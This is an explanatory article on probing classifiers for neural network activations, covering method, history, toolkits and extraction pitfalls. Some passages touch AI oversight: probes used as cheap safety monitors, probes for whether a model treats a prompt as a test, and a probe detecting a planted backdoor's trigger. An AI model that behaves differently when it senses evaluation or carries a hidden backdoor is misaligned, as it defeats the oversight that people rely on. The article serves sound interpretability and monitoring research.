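# General-purpose toolkits for probing neural representations, and when a tailored analysis is needed

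## What a diagnostic probe is and what a probing toolkit does

A diagnostic probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, while keeping the network fixed, to test whether that activity encodes some property of the input. For example, if a probe can predict from a language model's internal activity whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, that activity carries information about grammatical number. A probing toolkit is software that applies the same probing procedure to many networks and properties so that researchers can compare the results. Most probing work concerns language models, but the method also works for networks that process images or speech.

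### Layers, activations and the formal definition

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) from the previous layer, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new vector to the next layer. A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer then produces one vector for each token. These vectors are called activations, though many papers call them "representations". A single input therefore produces many activations that could be probed. For *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a study of whether activations differ between tests and real use, researchers trained one probe at each of a model's 80 layers for each of six datasets, a total of 480 probes for one model and one question.

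The standard account of the method is Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*. The original network f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its activation at layer l. The probe g maps that activation to a guess about the target property z. It is trained on a probing dataset of inputs x, each labeled with its correct value of z. The network f was usually trained on a different task with different data. For example, f might classify reviews as positive or negative, while z is the part of speech of each word. During probing, only the parameters of g change, and f is "frozen".

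The commonest probe is linear. With h for the activation, it computes

g(h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row per class, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two classes this shrinks to σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe is then a single direction w in the space of activations, and its output depends on how far an activation lies along that direction. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, often with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising.

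Belinkov writes the resulting score as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the probing dataset. When a paper reports that a model "encodes" something at 90%, changing any of these four may change that score.

### A worked example: singular or plural

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet were missing," the subject is plural, although the noun nearest the verb is singular. Does a vector that represents the whole sentence still encode that the subject is plural?

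*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) ran this experiment on sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. An automatic parser supplied the labels. The training set had 100,000 sentences, and the validation and test sets had 10,000 each. In each set, half the sentences had singular subjects and half had plural ones. The subject nouns in the test set did not occur as subjects in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural.

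The frozen network turns each sentence into one vector, and the probe learns from the 100,000 training vectors and their labels. The researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as the size of the probe, and report the score on the test set. They repeat the procedure with simpler inputs and with several versions of a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence in both directions.

| What the classifier receives | Test accuracy (%) |
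|---|---|
| Nothing (always the same guess) | 50.0 |
| Which words occur, weighted by rarity | 68.9 |
| Average of the sentence's word vectors | 82.1 |
| Vector from a BiLSTM with random weights | 85.8 |
| Vector from a BiLSTM trained to translate English into German | 90.9 |
| Vector from a BiLSTM trained to produce parse trees | 95.1 |

The 90.9 is weaker evidence that learning to translate teaches a network about subjects when compared with the rows above it. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's grammatical number is also the majority number in the sentence, so even the average of the word vectors, which ignores word order, scores 82.1. The untrained network, which has random weights but receives ready-made word vectors as input, scores within about five points of the translator. A version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored only 80.7, below the untrained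 network.

Errors in the labels also limit what a probe's score can show. The labels came from a parser, and one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found the parser right in 88.0% of them. If that estimate holds, a probe that scores much above 88% is reproducing some of the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues suspect this happened with the probe that scored 95.1%, because the network it was applied to had learned to imitate the same parser.

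### From 2016 to the two uses of today

Belinkov traces the first experiments of this kind to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Several groups developed the method into its present form a year later. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named it a "probe" and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. They attached linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each to predict the object in the picture. The error fell at nearly every step, from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 after the last block of layers.

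The later probes did better even though each layer computes its output from the layer before it, and so can lose information about the picture but cannot add any. They did better because the information takes a form that is easier for a linear classifier to pick out as depth increases. A probe's score therefore reflects how accessible a property is to that probe, and a property can be present without being accessible.

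Also in 2016, Adi, Kermany and colleagues probed sentence vectors for length, word content and word order in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, with a procedure meant for sentence vectors produced by any method. The phrase "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, whose *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017) extends their workshop paper of the year before. They trained a small network to solve sums with nested brackets, then tested two procedures it might be using. One finishes each bracket before combining the results, and the other keeps a running total. For each procedure, they worked out which intermediate values the network should hold after every symbol and trained linear probes to predict them. On long sums, the predictions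 correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results. Probing for the steps of a hypothetical algorithm is a much more ambitious use than testing for singular and plural.

Finding out what a network encodes is still one of the two main uses of probes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies a linear probe to six open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families to test whether their activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

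The other use is monitoring. A company that runs a language model for the public wants to catch dangerous requests, but having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the model has already computed while answering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that passed the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) similarly combines linear probes with separate classifiers. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, both Anthropic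 and Google DeepMind now run systems in which a probe does the first screening.

### Four things a toolkit can leave open

A toolkit is agnostic about a part of the experiment when the user can swap that part without rewriting the toolkit. The four parts are the network, the target property, the probe and the metric that scores the probe. Researchers often call a toolkit "model-agnostic" or "general" without saying which of these parts they mean.

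A toolkit can support different networks in two ways. It can read vectors from a file, which lets it work with anything that produces vectors, but the user then has to extract the activations, the step where networks differ most. Or the toolkit can run the network and extract the activations itself. With CCS-Lib, a package that Laurito and colleagues (2025) built for eliciting latent knowledge from language models, one command downloads a model and a dataset from the Hugging Face repository, extracts the activations, and fits and evaluates the probes.

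A toolkit is open about the property if users can bring their own labels. The tasks of Conneau and colleagues are open only about the network. They work with any encoder that turns a sentence into a vector, but they test a fixed set of ten properties.

The range of available probes has grown since 2016. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear probes with three other kinds. One measures how close an activation is to the average of the positive examples and to the average of the negative ones. Another learns how much weight to give each token. The third works on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Accuracy is the most familiar metric for probes, but there are others, and some require training several probes to produce one number.

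Few tools leave all four open. The Python library *probelab*, available on PyPI, lets the user pick any concept but fits only linear probes, and only in transformers (the design behind most current language models) with public weights. *Universal and Independent* (2022) presents a framework for probing in many languages that focuses on a standard data format and a single engine for different models. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) introduced the toolkit Probe-Ably and explicitly claims that it leaves all four open.

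Even when a toolkit accepts any probe, the user still has to choose one, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that every type of probe makes a structural assumption. For example, a linear probe can only do well if the property relates linearly to the activations.

### What a high score establishes

A high score on held-out data shows that this probe can predict the property from these activations on similar data. Researchers have often concluded more than that. Hupkes and colleagues took high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information in question, and Belinkov finds that early work largely took such inferences for granted.

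The largest of these steps goes from "a probe can predict it" to "the network uses it". The set-up does not support this step, because the network finished training before the probe existed and the probe's score does not depend on anything the network does after layer l. The information may be left over from earlier processing that later layers do not use, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Belinkov cites experiments in which researchers erased a property from the activations and then checked the network's performance on its own task. Properties that probes predicted well did not always matter to that performance. Determining whether the network uses a property requires a causal test of this sort, in which researchers change the activations and observe the output.

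*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that the activations of five models held a usable signal that did not show up in their answers. Probes told vulnerable code from safe code with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77, while the same models scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance, when asked for a yes or no. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since they had trained on examples from the same source.

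A probe may also detect a different property from the one it is named for. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model's activations mark a prompt as a test. Some of the prompts belonged to ordinary use but were laid out like benchmark questions. The standard probes labelled more than 94% of these as tests at every layer examined, because they had learned to detect the layout. Probes trained on data in which layout and context varied independently did learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

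Low scores can also be misinterpreted. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not usefully. One of Conneau and colleagues' networks had learned to reproduce its input sentence word for word from the sentence vector, so the vector must hold a good deal of information about the words. Yet a probe for which of 1,000 words the sentence contained scored only 17.5% on this network's vectors, compared with 88.8% on vectors from the same network with random weights. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the trained network stores the words in a form too complex for the probe to extract.

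How much the causal question matters depends on how the probe is used. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only needs detection, so the causal question can be left for later. Their example is a model with a planted backdoor, where a simple linear probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, a monitor that has learned the layout of its training prompts instead of what it should detect will fail in deployment, even if no one makes a causal claim about it.

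### What a common procedure gains and loses

Before probing tasks became common, many methods for looking inside a sentence encoder depended on the details of its architecture, and Conneau and colleagues objected that such methods could not compare one encoder with another. Applying the same procedure to every encoder makes the comparison possible. In the table above, the untrained network's row can be compared with the others only because every network was tested on the same sentences, with the same split and the same kind of probe. Shared software also saves each group from rewriting the pipeline and introducing its own errors in the baselines.

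The drawback of a toolkit is that someone has fixed the choices in advance. Researchers must name the property before they start, and Belinkov notes that this limits them to existing labelled datasets, which are often in English. A standard probe may also work in one setting and fail in another. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and designed new kinds of probe to handle them. Researchers found the layout problem in the evaluation-awareness probes by using prompts written for that one question. Tailored analyses like these find things that a general pipeline would have missed, but their results are hard to compare with those of other studies. Anyone planning a probing study therefore has to decide how much a standard procedure can settle, and when an analysis built around one model, property or use is worth the loss of comparability.

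## Getting comparable activations out of different models

To compare two models, a toolkit needs activations from corresponding places in each. How easily others can check this correspondence depends partly on whether the toolkit reads the activations from a file or extracts them itself.

### Files and hooks

A file of precomputed activations is a table with a row for each example, a column for each dimension of the vector, and a label for each row. lmprobe, a Python library for training probes on language models, can fit a classifier to such a table without loading a model, so the activations can come from any kind of network. But you can't tell from the values alone how they were extracted. Two tables with 4,096 columns look alike even if one holds the last token at layer 10 and the other an average over all tokens at layer 20. If the tables come from two models and nobody recorded the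 extraction settings, a difference in probe scores could be due to the models or to the settings.

With live access, the toolkit runs the model itself and uses hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to one component of the network. Each time the component runs, the hook receives its output and can save or change it. The experiment's code specifies the model, component and token, and others can read and rerun it. The library tdhook, for example, attaches a probe to every component whose name matches a pattern, so one pattern can cover all the layers. However, the names come from the model's code, so a pattern that fits one model may match nothing in another. An update to the code can also change what a hook receives.

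### Three libraries for live access

Hugging Face's transformers library contains the code for most open language models, but each model family has its own names for the same parts. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, *nnterp*, 2025).

In 2025 researchers had two main ways to deal with this. TransformerLens reimplemented every architecture behind a single interface, so that code for one model also worked on the others. However, someone had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and the copy could give slightly different numbers from the original. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2025) presents NNsight, which wraps the original code instead. It returns the model's exact activations and works with any architecture in the Hugging Face library, but it keeps the original code's inconsistent names. It can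 also run experiments on remote servers, which helps researchers study models too large for their own machines.

Dumas built nnterp on top of NNsight to combine common names with exact activations. For each architecture, nnterp has a dictionary that maps the original names to standard ones. In GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. In Llama, `model.layers` becomes `layers` and little else changes. Every model then has the same outline, with an embedding that turns tokens into vectors, a list of layers, a final normalisation and an output step. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. `layers_output[5]` returns the output of the sixth layer in any supported model. If nnterp does not recognise an architecture, the user can supply the dictionary.

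A wrong entry in the dictionary would give wrong activations, so nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model:

1. The outputs of the components have the expected shapes.
2. The attention probabilities, which set how much each token draws on the others, sum to 1. This applies only if the user has switched on access to them, which requires a slower version of attention.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output. If it does not, the hook is probably attached to something the model does not use.
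4. Skipping layers preserves causality, meaning that a change does not affect anything that comes before it.

Dumas describes these as sanity checks that cannot guarantee correctness. According to nnterp's documentation, an untested architecture that loads without an error is "probably working correctly". Some mistakes would still pass. For example, a layer's input and output have the same shape, and changing either affects the model's answer, so a hook on the wrong one could pass the first and third checks.

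### The transformers 4.54 bug

Before version 4.54 of the transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple whose first item was the activation tensor, so researchers' code read item 0 of the layer's output. In version 4.54, these layers began returning the tensor directly.

Suppose a batch contains 8 texts of 200 tokens, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. Item 0 of the tuple is the full 8 × 200 × 4,096 array, while item 0 of the tensor is a 200 × 4,096 slice containing only the first text's activations. Python raises no error in either case. A hook that sets item 0 to zero would erase the layer's output for all eight texts before the update, but only for the first text after it. A quick test on a single sentence would not reveal the problem, because the hook works correctly in both versions when the batch contains one text.

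Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, describe a clean-up of the code that handles hidden states, but none of the six items under "Breaking changes" mentions the new return type.

The same kind of change can also cause an obvious failure. In *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, sbhavani (2026) repaired an NVIDIA example that had its own version of a Llama layer. The program had stopped working because that layer still returned a tuple, while the surrounding code now expected a tensor. sbhavani traces the change to version 4.57, three versions later than Dumas does.

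The transformers library is still changing quickly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 on October 29, 2026. Since version 5.0, according to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, the library can merge the separate query, key and value steps of attention into one when it loads a model. A hook on the query step alone would then have nothing to attach to. An update can also change the activations themselves. DepScope, which tracks breaking changes in software packages, lists a correction to the attention of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 that may prevent researchers from reproducing earlier results. A probing study should therefore report the library version as well as the model name.

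### How the libraries changed in 2026

TransformerLens no longer reimplements models by default. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced that the library now wraps the Hugging Face code in an adapter that maps each architecture's parts to standard components. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with the original model's. The trade-off that Dumas described has therefore largely disappeared, because TransformerLens and nnterp both provide common names for the original code. The old loading method still works in version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove it. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide warns that the acceptance tests are out of use for now, so changes to the library are merged almost untested.

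The new version can also return different activations for the same model, text and hook name. By default, the old version modified a model's weights on loading without changing its predictions. For instance, it centered the weights that write to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, the new version keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. A probe trained on the old activations may therefore do worse on the new ones.

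NNsight went from version 0.5.15 in January to 0.8.4 in late November, according to NNsight's *Releases* (2026). It still uses each model's own names, and the output type still varies between components. A GPT-2 layer now returns a plain tensor, while its attention component returns a tuple. An earlier NNsight guide reads the GPT-2 layer with `output[0]`, which in a current project selects the first text in the batch, as in the 4.54 bug.

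A newer option is interp-engine, which Lin presents in *Introducing* (2026). It runs the interpretability site Neuronpedia and builds on vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly. Lin reports that it has more than 40 times the throughput of the Hugging Face library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It has 34 standard hook points across all architectures. Lin compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other tools and found several errors in the other tools. Before a long run, researchers can do a small version of this check by extracting activations from a few texts with two libraries and comparing the vectors.

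Models can have different architectures even when a toolkit gives their parts the same names. In most language models, each token has one residual stream, so the output of layer 10 is one vector per token. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the ordinary residual connections with what Hugging Face's *Release v5.8.0* calls "Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections", which carry several streams in parallel. A researcher comparing it with Llama has to pick one stream, average the streams or join them into a longer vector, and no library can determine which of these corresponds to Llama's single vector.

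### Choosing the layer

Tools and papers number layers differently. According to a reply to Trenton in the Hugging Face forum thread *Hidden states embedding tensors*, a 12-layer model returns 13 hidden states because the first is the embedding. Entry 10 in that list is the output of the tenth layer. In nnterp, which counts from zero and leaves out the embedding, `layers_output[10]` is the output of the eleventh. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* takes activations from the input of a layer, so its layer 11 corresponds to `layers_output[10]` in nnterp.

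Using the same layer number in both models makes sense if they share an architecture, as they do when one is a further-trained version of the other. Otherwise the number can be misleading, since layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one.

Matching by relative depth solves this problem by pairing layer 16 of the smaller model with layer 40 of the larger. lmprobe supports this by accepting candidate layers as fractions, such as 0.25 and 0.5. The method assumes that models spread their processing over their layers in similar proportions, which may not be true. In the code-security study, cross-validation selected layer 17 for Llama-3.1 8B and layer 7 for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. The DeepSeek model has more layers, so matching Llama's layer 17 by relative depth would have given a layer later than 17.

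The third option is to train a probe at every layer and use the best one for each model. This is the fairest choice for testing whether a probe can read the property anywhere in the model. It takes more compute, and an 80-layer model has more chances of a lucky high score than a 32-layer one. Researchers therefore need to choose the layer on validation data and report the score on separate test data. Publishing the scores for all layers also lets readers compare the models at any depth.

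### Choosing the tokens

If the target property belongs to a whole text, the researcher has to turn many token vectors into one prediction. The simplest way is to use the vector at a single position. Most current language models read from left to right, so only the last token can carry information from the entire text, which makes it the usual choice and lmprobe's default. Its vector may also carry a lot of information about the next word, or about the punctuation mark it represents. Older models such as BERT read in both directions and put a special token at the start of the text for use in classification. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an explanation library built on NNsight, recommends this token for classification and ordinary tokens for text generation.

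When texts are processed in a batch, the software usually adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If the padding comes at the end, the last position of a shorter text holds padding, so an activation taken there is not that of the text's last token.

Pooling combines all the tokens, either before the probe or after it. Let h₁ to h_T be the activations of a text's T tokens, and let a linear probe give token t the score

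s_t = w·h_t + b.

Pooling before the probe means averaging the activations into one vector h̄ and scoring that vector. Pooling after the probe means scoring every token and then combining the scores. For averages, the order does not affect a linear score, because

w·h̄ + b = (s₁ + … + s_T)/T.

The order of scoring and pooling matters if the probe turns scores into probabilities before averaging, or if it pools by a method other than averaging. Suppose one token in a text of 200 scores 10 and the other 199 score −1. The average score is −0.945, which corresponds to a probability of 0.28, so the probe does not flag the text. Taking the highest score instead gives 10, a probability above 0.999.

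Taking the highest token score suits properties that can depend on a single phrase, such as a dangerous request inside a long document. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, so long texts score higher than short ones. Averaging the scores suits properties that hold throughout the text, such as its language. A probe can also learn how to weight the tokens, as some of the Gemini probes do.

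The word "max" is ambiguous in reports of probing experiments. In lmprobe, it normally means the highest score the probe gives any token. The setting `activation:max` instead takes the highest value in each dimension across tokens before the probe runs. Those values can come from different tokens, so the resulting vector may not resemble any single token's activation.

Two models may also split the same text into different tokens, so the fifth token in one may belong to a different word from the fifth token in another. Even within one model, the split can depend on context. In an example from Dumas, "London" is a single token after a space but begins with the token "Lon" without one. For properties of words, such as part of speech, researchers can use character positions to find the tokens that cover a word, then take the last token's activation or the average. The last token is the natural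 choice in a left-to-right model because its activation is the first that can depend on the whole word. An average uses all the pieces and depends less on the reading direction. For whole texts, averaging over tokens gives more weight to words that a model splits into many pieces, so the same words can be weighted differently in each model.

### Scale, precision and width

Activations can be much larger in one model than in another, which affects probes with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the penalty is λ‖w‖², where λ sets its strength, and model A's activations are ten times the size of model B's. A probe on A can produce the same scores with weights a tenth as large, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. The same λ therefore restricts the probe on B far more.

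A common remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set. This is lmprobe's default when a probe combines several layers, because otherwise the layer with the largest values would dominate. However, standardising makes a dimension that barely varies, and may contain only noise, as prominent as the others. Using a single mean and standard deviation for the whole layer corrects the overall scale and preserves the differences between dimensions. Leaving the activations as they are is simplest if the researcher later wants to use the probe's direction to change the model's activations, but the researcher must then tune λ separately for each model.

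Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Full precision uses 32 bits and half precision uses 16, which halves the memory but introduces rounding errors. The code-security study ran all five of its models in the same half-precision format, float16, so that precision could not explain differences between them. Rounding has a larger effect on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks, because a tiny error can change which networks the model selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on one such model, Mixtral, in which the half-precision errors in the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is small for most probing purposes, but this overall figure is a poor guide to the errors on tokens where the selection changed.

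The precision of the stored activations is a separate setting. Many models run in bfloat16, which uses 2 bytes per number like float16 but has fewer digits and a far greater range. float16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so saving their activations in float16 can turn extreme values into infinities.

Activation vectors also differ in width between models, with 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. A two-class linear probe has one weight per dimension plus an offset, so it has 769 parameters for GPT-2 and 4,097 for Llama. A linear probe with at least as many parameters as training examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones. With 2,000 examples, the Llama probe could therefore get a perfect training score without learning anything about the property being probed, while the GPT-2 probe generally could not.

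More training examples or a stronger penalty reduce this problem and keep all the information in the activations. The alternative is to compress both models' activations to the same width, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The two probes then have the same number of parameters. But if a property accounts for very little of the variation, the compression can remove it, and the model will wrongly appear not to encode it.

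### Storing and sharing activations

Extraction is often the slowest part of a probing study. Since the network is frozen, a given text always produces the same activations under the same settings, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers can therefore extract them once, save them in a cache and train as many probes on them as they like. The limit is disk space. For 10,000 texts of 200 tokens, with 4,096 dimensions at 2 bytes each, one layer takes

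10,000 × 200 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 GB.

| What the researcher stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token, one layer | 16.4 GB |
| Every token, 32 layers | 524 GB |
| One pooled vector per text, 32 layers | 2.6 GB |
| One pooled vector per text at 32 layers, plus every token at three layers | 51.8 GB |

Full precision would double these figures. lmprobe caches activations automatically and can store them in half precision. Users can also set a size limit, beyond which lmprobe deletes the least recently used activations.

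lmprobe can also upload a cache to Hugging Face as a dataset. Other researchers can then download a single layer and train probes without running the model, which matters if the model needs hardware they do not have. It also helps comparison, since two groups that use the same dataset know that differences between their probes do not come from extraction. However, a shared dataset is again a file of precomputed vectors. To make it interpretable, its publisher has to state the exact model, the software version, the layer numbering, the token position, the pooling method and the precision.

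Pooling before storage makes the cache 200 times smaller in this example, but it permanently discards the activations of individual tokens. In the shared dataset example in lmprobe's documentation, each text has one row per layer. Someone who downloads such a dataset can compare layers and types of classifier, but cannot look for the highest-scoring token, probe individual words, switch from the last token to the average, or train a probe that learns how to weight the tokens.

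The last row of the table is a compromise. The researcher first probes pooled vectors from all the layers, then stores every token at the three layers that look most useful. This can miss a layer where the property is present in only a few tokens, because averaging over the tokens may obscure it. Storing the last token as well as the average for every layer takes only another 2.6 GB and lets the researcher probe either one.

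A causal test requires live access to the model, even with a complete cache, because the later layers have to run on the changed activations.

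## How a probing toolkit organises an experiment

After extraction, a probing study consists of many small training runs. The researcher has to decide which probes to train on which activations, match each result with the right control, and record the settings behind every score. Ferreira and colleagues built Probe-Ably to do this bookkeeping. Its design is useful to study because nearly every decision has its own file or piece of code. Newer toolkits leave out some of these parts, mostly because people now use toolkits for a different purpose.

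### What goes into Probe-Ably and what comes out

Probe-Ably does not run the network under study. The user supplies:

- a table for each target property, with the examples and their labels
- a table for each layer or model, with one activation vector per example
- optionally, a table of labels for a control task
- a configuration file that lists the tables and the settings of the experiment.

A control task has the same inputs as the real task but random labels. If a probe can learn the random labels too, its high score on the real property may come more from the probe's flexibility than from the content of the activations.

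The configuration file is in JSON, a text format for nested settings. It lists the properties and, under each property, the activation files to probe. It also sets the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the metrics and the types of probe. For each type, the user gives the batch size, the number of passes through the training data and the number of configurations to try. A configuration is one set of values for the probe's adjustable options, such as penalty strength or hidden layer size.

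To compare four layers of BERT on part of speech, a researcher lists one property in the file, with four activation files under it. Adding a fifth layer requires no code changes, only one more table and three more entries in the file: a name, the location of the activations and the location of the control labels.

Probe-Ably then runs in three stages. In data processing, it loads the tables, generates control labels if the user hasn't supplied any, and picks configurations from a grid of values. In training, it fits all the probes. In evaluation, it calculates the metrics and plots them in a web browser, usually against probe complexity. The researcher gets a curve for each layer or model and checks whether one stays above the others.

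### Adding a probe

Users can extend Probe-Ably through abstract classes, which are templates that list the functions a new component must have. The rest of the program calls only those functions, so it works with any component that has them.

To add a new probe, the user writes two functions. `forward` turns activations into predictions and a training loss, and `get_complexity` returns a number that measures how flexible the probe is. The user also writes a short file that gives the location of the new code and the options to vary.

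The probe has to report its own complexity because no single measure suits every type of probe. A linear probe on BERT's 768-dimensional activations with ten classes has 7,690 parameters however strong its penalty, so the parameter count cannot distinguish a heavily penalised linear probe from an unpenalised one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore measure a linear probe's complexity by the nuclear norm of its weight matrix, which shrinks as the penalty grows. For multi-layer perceptrons, which are small networks with hidden layers, they count the parameters.

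These two measures have different units, so a norm of 20 cannot be compared with a count of 20,000 parameters. Probe-Ably can therefore compare two layers under one type of probe, but it cannot show whether a perceptron beats a linear probe of equal complexity. It also cannot check whether a user's own function returns a sensible number.

### Adding a metric

Probe-Ably has separate templates for intra-model metrics, which need one trained probe, and inter-model metrics, which need several. Accuracy and training loss are intra-model metrics. The main inter-model metric is selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real labels with the accuracy of an identically configured probe trained on the control labels.

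The distinction matters because the two kinds of metric become available at different times. A probe's accuracy can guide its own training and help to choose between configurations. Selectivity can be computed only after both twin probes have finished training, so Ferreira and colleagues reserve inter-model metrics for reporting. The pipeline also has to record which probes belong together. Software that trains and returns a single classifier has no obvious place to compute such a metric.

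Choosing a configuration by accuracy and only reporting selectivity can mean passing over a much more selective configuration. Suppose configuration A scores 96% on the real labels and 80% on the control labels, while B scores 94% and 55%. A has the higher accuracy and is selected, although its selectivity is only 16 points and B's is 39. The researcher will notice this if the plot includes all the configurations, but not if the software returns only the selected one.

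The automatic control labels can also make selectivity less useful. If every example gets an independent random label, a flexible probe may memorise the training labels, but it cannot use them to predict the test labels. Its control score on the test set then stays near chance however flexible it is, and selectivity is just accuracy minus a constant. Hewitt and Liang's control task for word properties solves this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn that "the" has label 7 and use this on the test set, so memorisation raises the control score. Ferreira and colleagues supplied this task as a custom control in their own case study.

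### The BERT case study

The case study used linear probes to predict part of speech from different layers of BERT, over 50 runs. The sentences and labels came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of grammatically annotated English. The results agreed with an earlier finding by Tenney and colleagues that syntactic information such as part of speech is more prevalent in BERT's earlier layers.

This shows that the pipeline runs from start to finish and can reproduce a known pattern. It is a weak test of the claim that Probe-Ably works with any representation, property, probe and metric, because it covers one model, one property and one type of probe. Reproducing a known pattern also does not rule out errors that leave the order of the layers unchanged, such as one that raises every score by the same amount.

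Ferreira and colleagues warn that smaller vectors can reach their best accuracy at a lower probe complexity, which makes them look better than larger ones if the researcher tests only simple probes. Comparing layers of this BERT model also avoids this problem because they all have the same width, but it would arise if the researcher compared BERT with Llama.

### How many probes an experiment needs

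Ferreira and colleagues give the number of probes as

n × m × z × k,

where n is the number of representations (layers or models), m the number of properties, z the number of probe types and k the number of configurations for each type. With 4 layers, 3 properties, 2 probe types and 50 configurations, this is

4 × 3 × 2 × 50 = 1,200 probes.

Control tasks double the total to 2,400 probes, and repeating each probe with five random seeds brings it to 12,000. At 30 seconds per probe, running them all on one processor would take 100 hours.

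The 480 probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* use only one configuration for each layer and dataset. This was possible because each probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups, which leaves no penalty to tune. The researchers then kept the probe with the highest AUROC from each dataset. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

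*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* searches more widely for a single property. For each layer, it tries four ways of pooling the tokens and three penalties with five-fold cross-validation, for a total of 60 fits. A sweep over all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B would take 1,920 fits.

There are several ways to shrink the 12,000-probe experiment:

| Change | Probes left | What the researcher loses |
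|---|---|---|
| 2 layers instead of 4 | 6,000 | May miss the layer where the property is easiest to read |
| 1 property instead of 3 | 4,000 | Has no other property for comparison |
| Linear probes only | 6,000 | Cannot tell a property in a non-linear form from an absent one |
| 10 configurations instead of 50 | 2,400 | Gets coarser curves |
| Controls for one configuration in five | 7,200 | Knows selectivity at fewer points |
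| One seed for linear probes, five for perceptrons | 7,200 | Cannot see how linear results vary with the random control labels |

Of the ways to reduce the number of runs, using fewer random seeds for linear probes often loses the least information. With fixed data and the usual squared penalty, a linear probe has a single best solution, which every seed reaches if training runs long enough. Multilayer perceptrons can reach different solutions from different seeds, so it is worth running them with several.

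Using only one configuration leaves just 240 probes, but removes the main evidence Probe-Ably offers. Ferreira and colleagues find a comparison more convincing when it holds across a range of complexities. With one configuration, layer 6 might beat layer 9 only because the chosen penalty suits layer 6.

The formula leaves out the amount of training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) kept the probe fixed and varied the training data. The main experiment used three properties, four language models to write the examples, two levels of detail in their instructions, seven training-set sizes and up to eight random draws at each size. That makes about 1,300 probe fits for one layer of one model.

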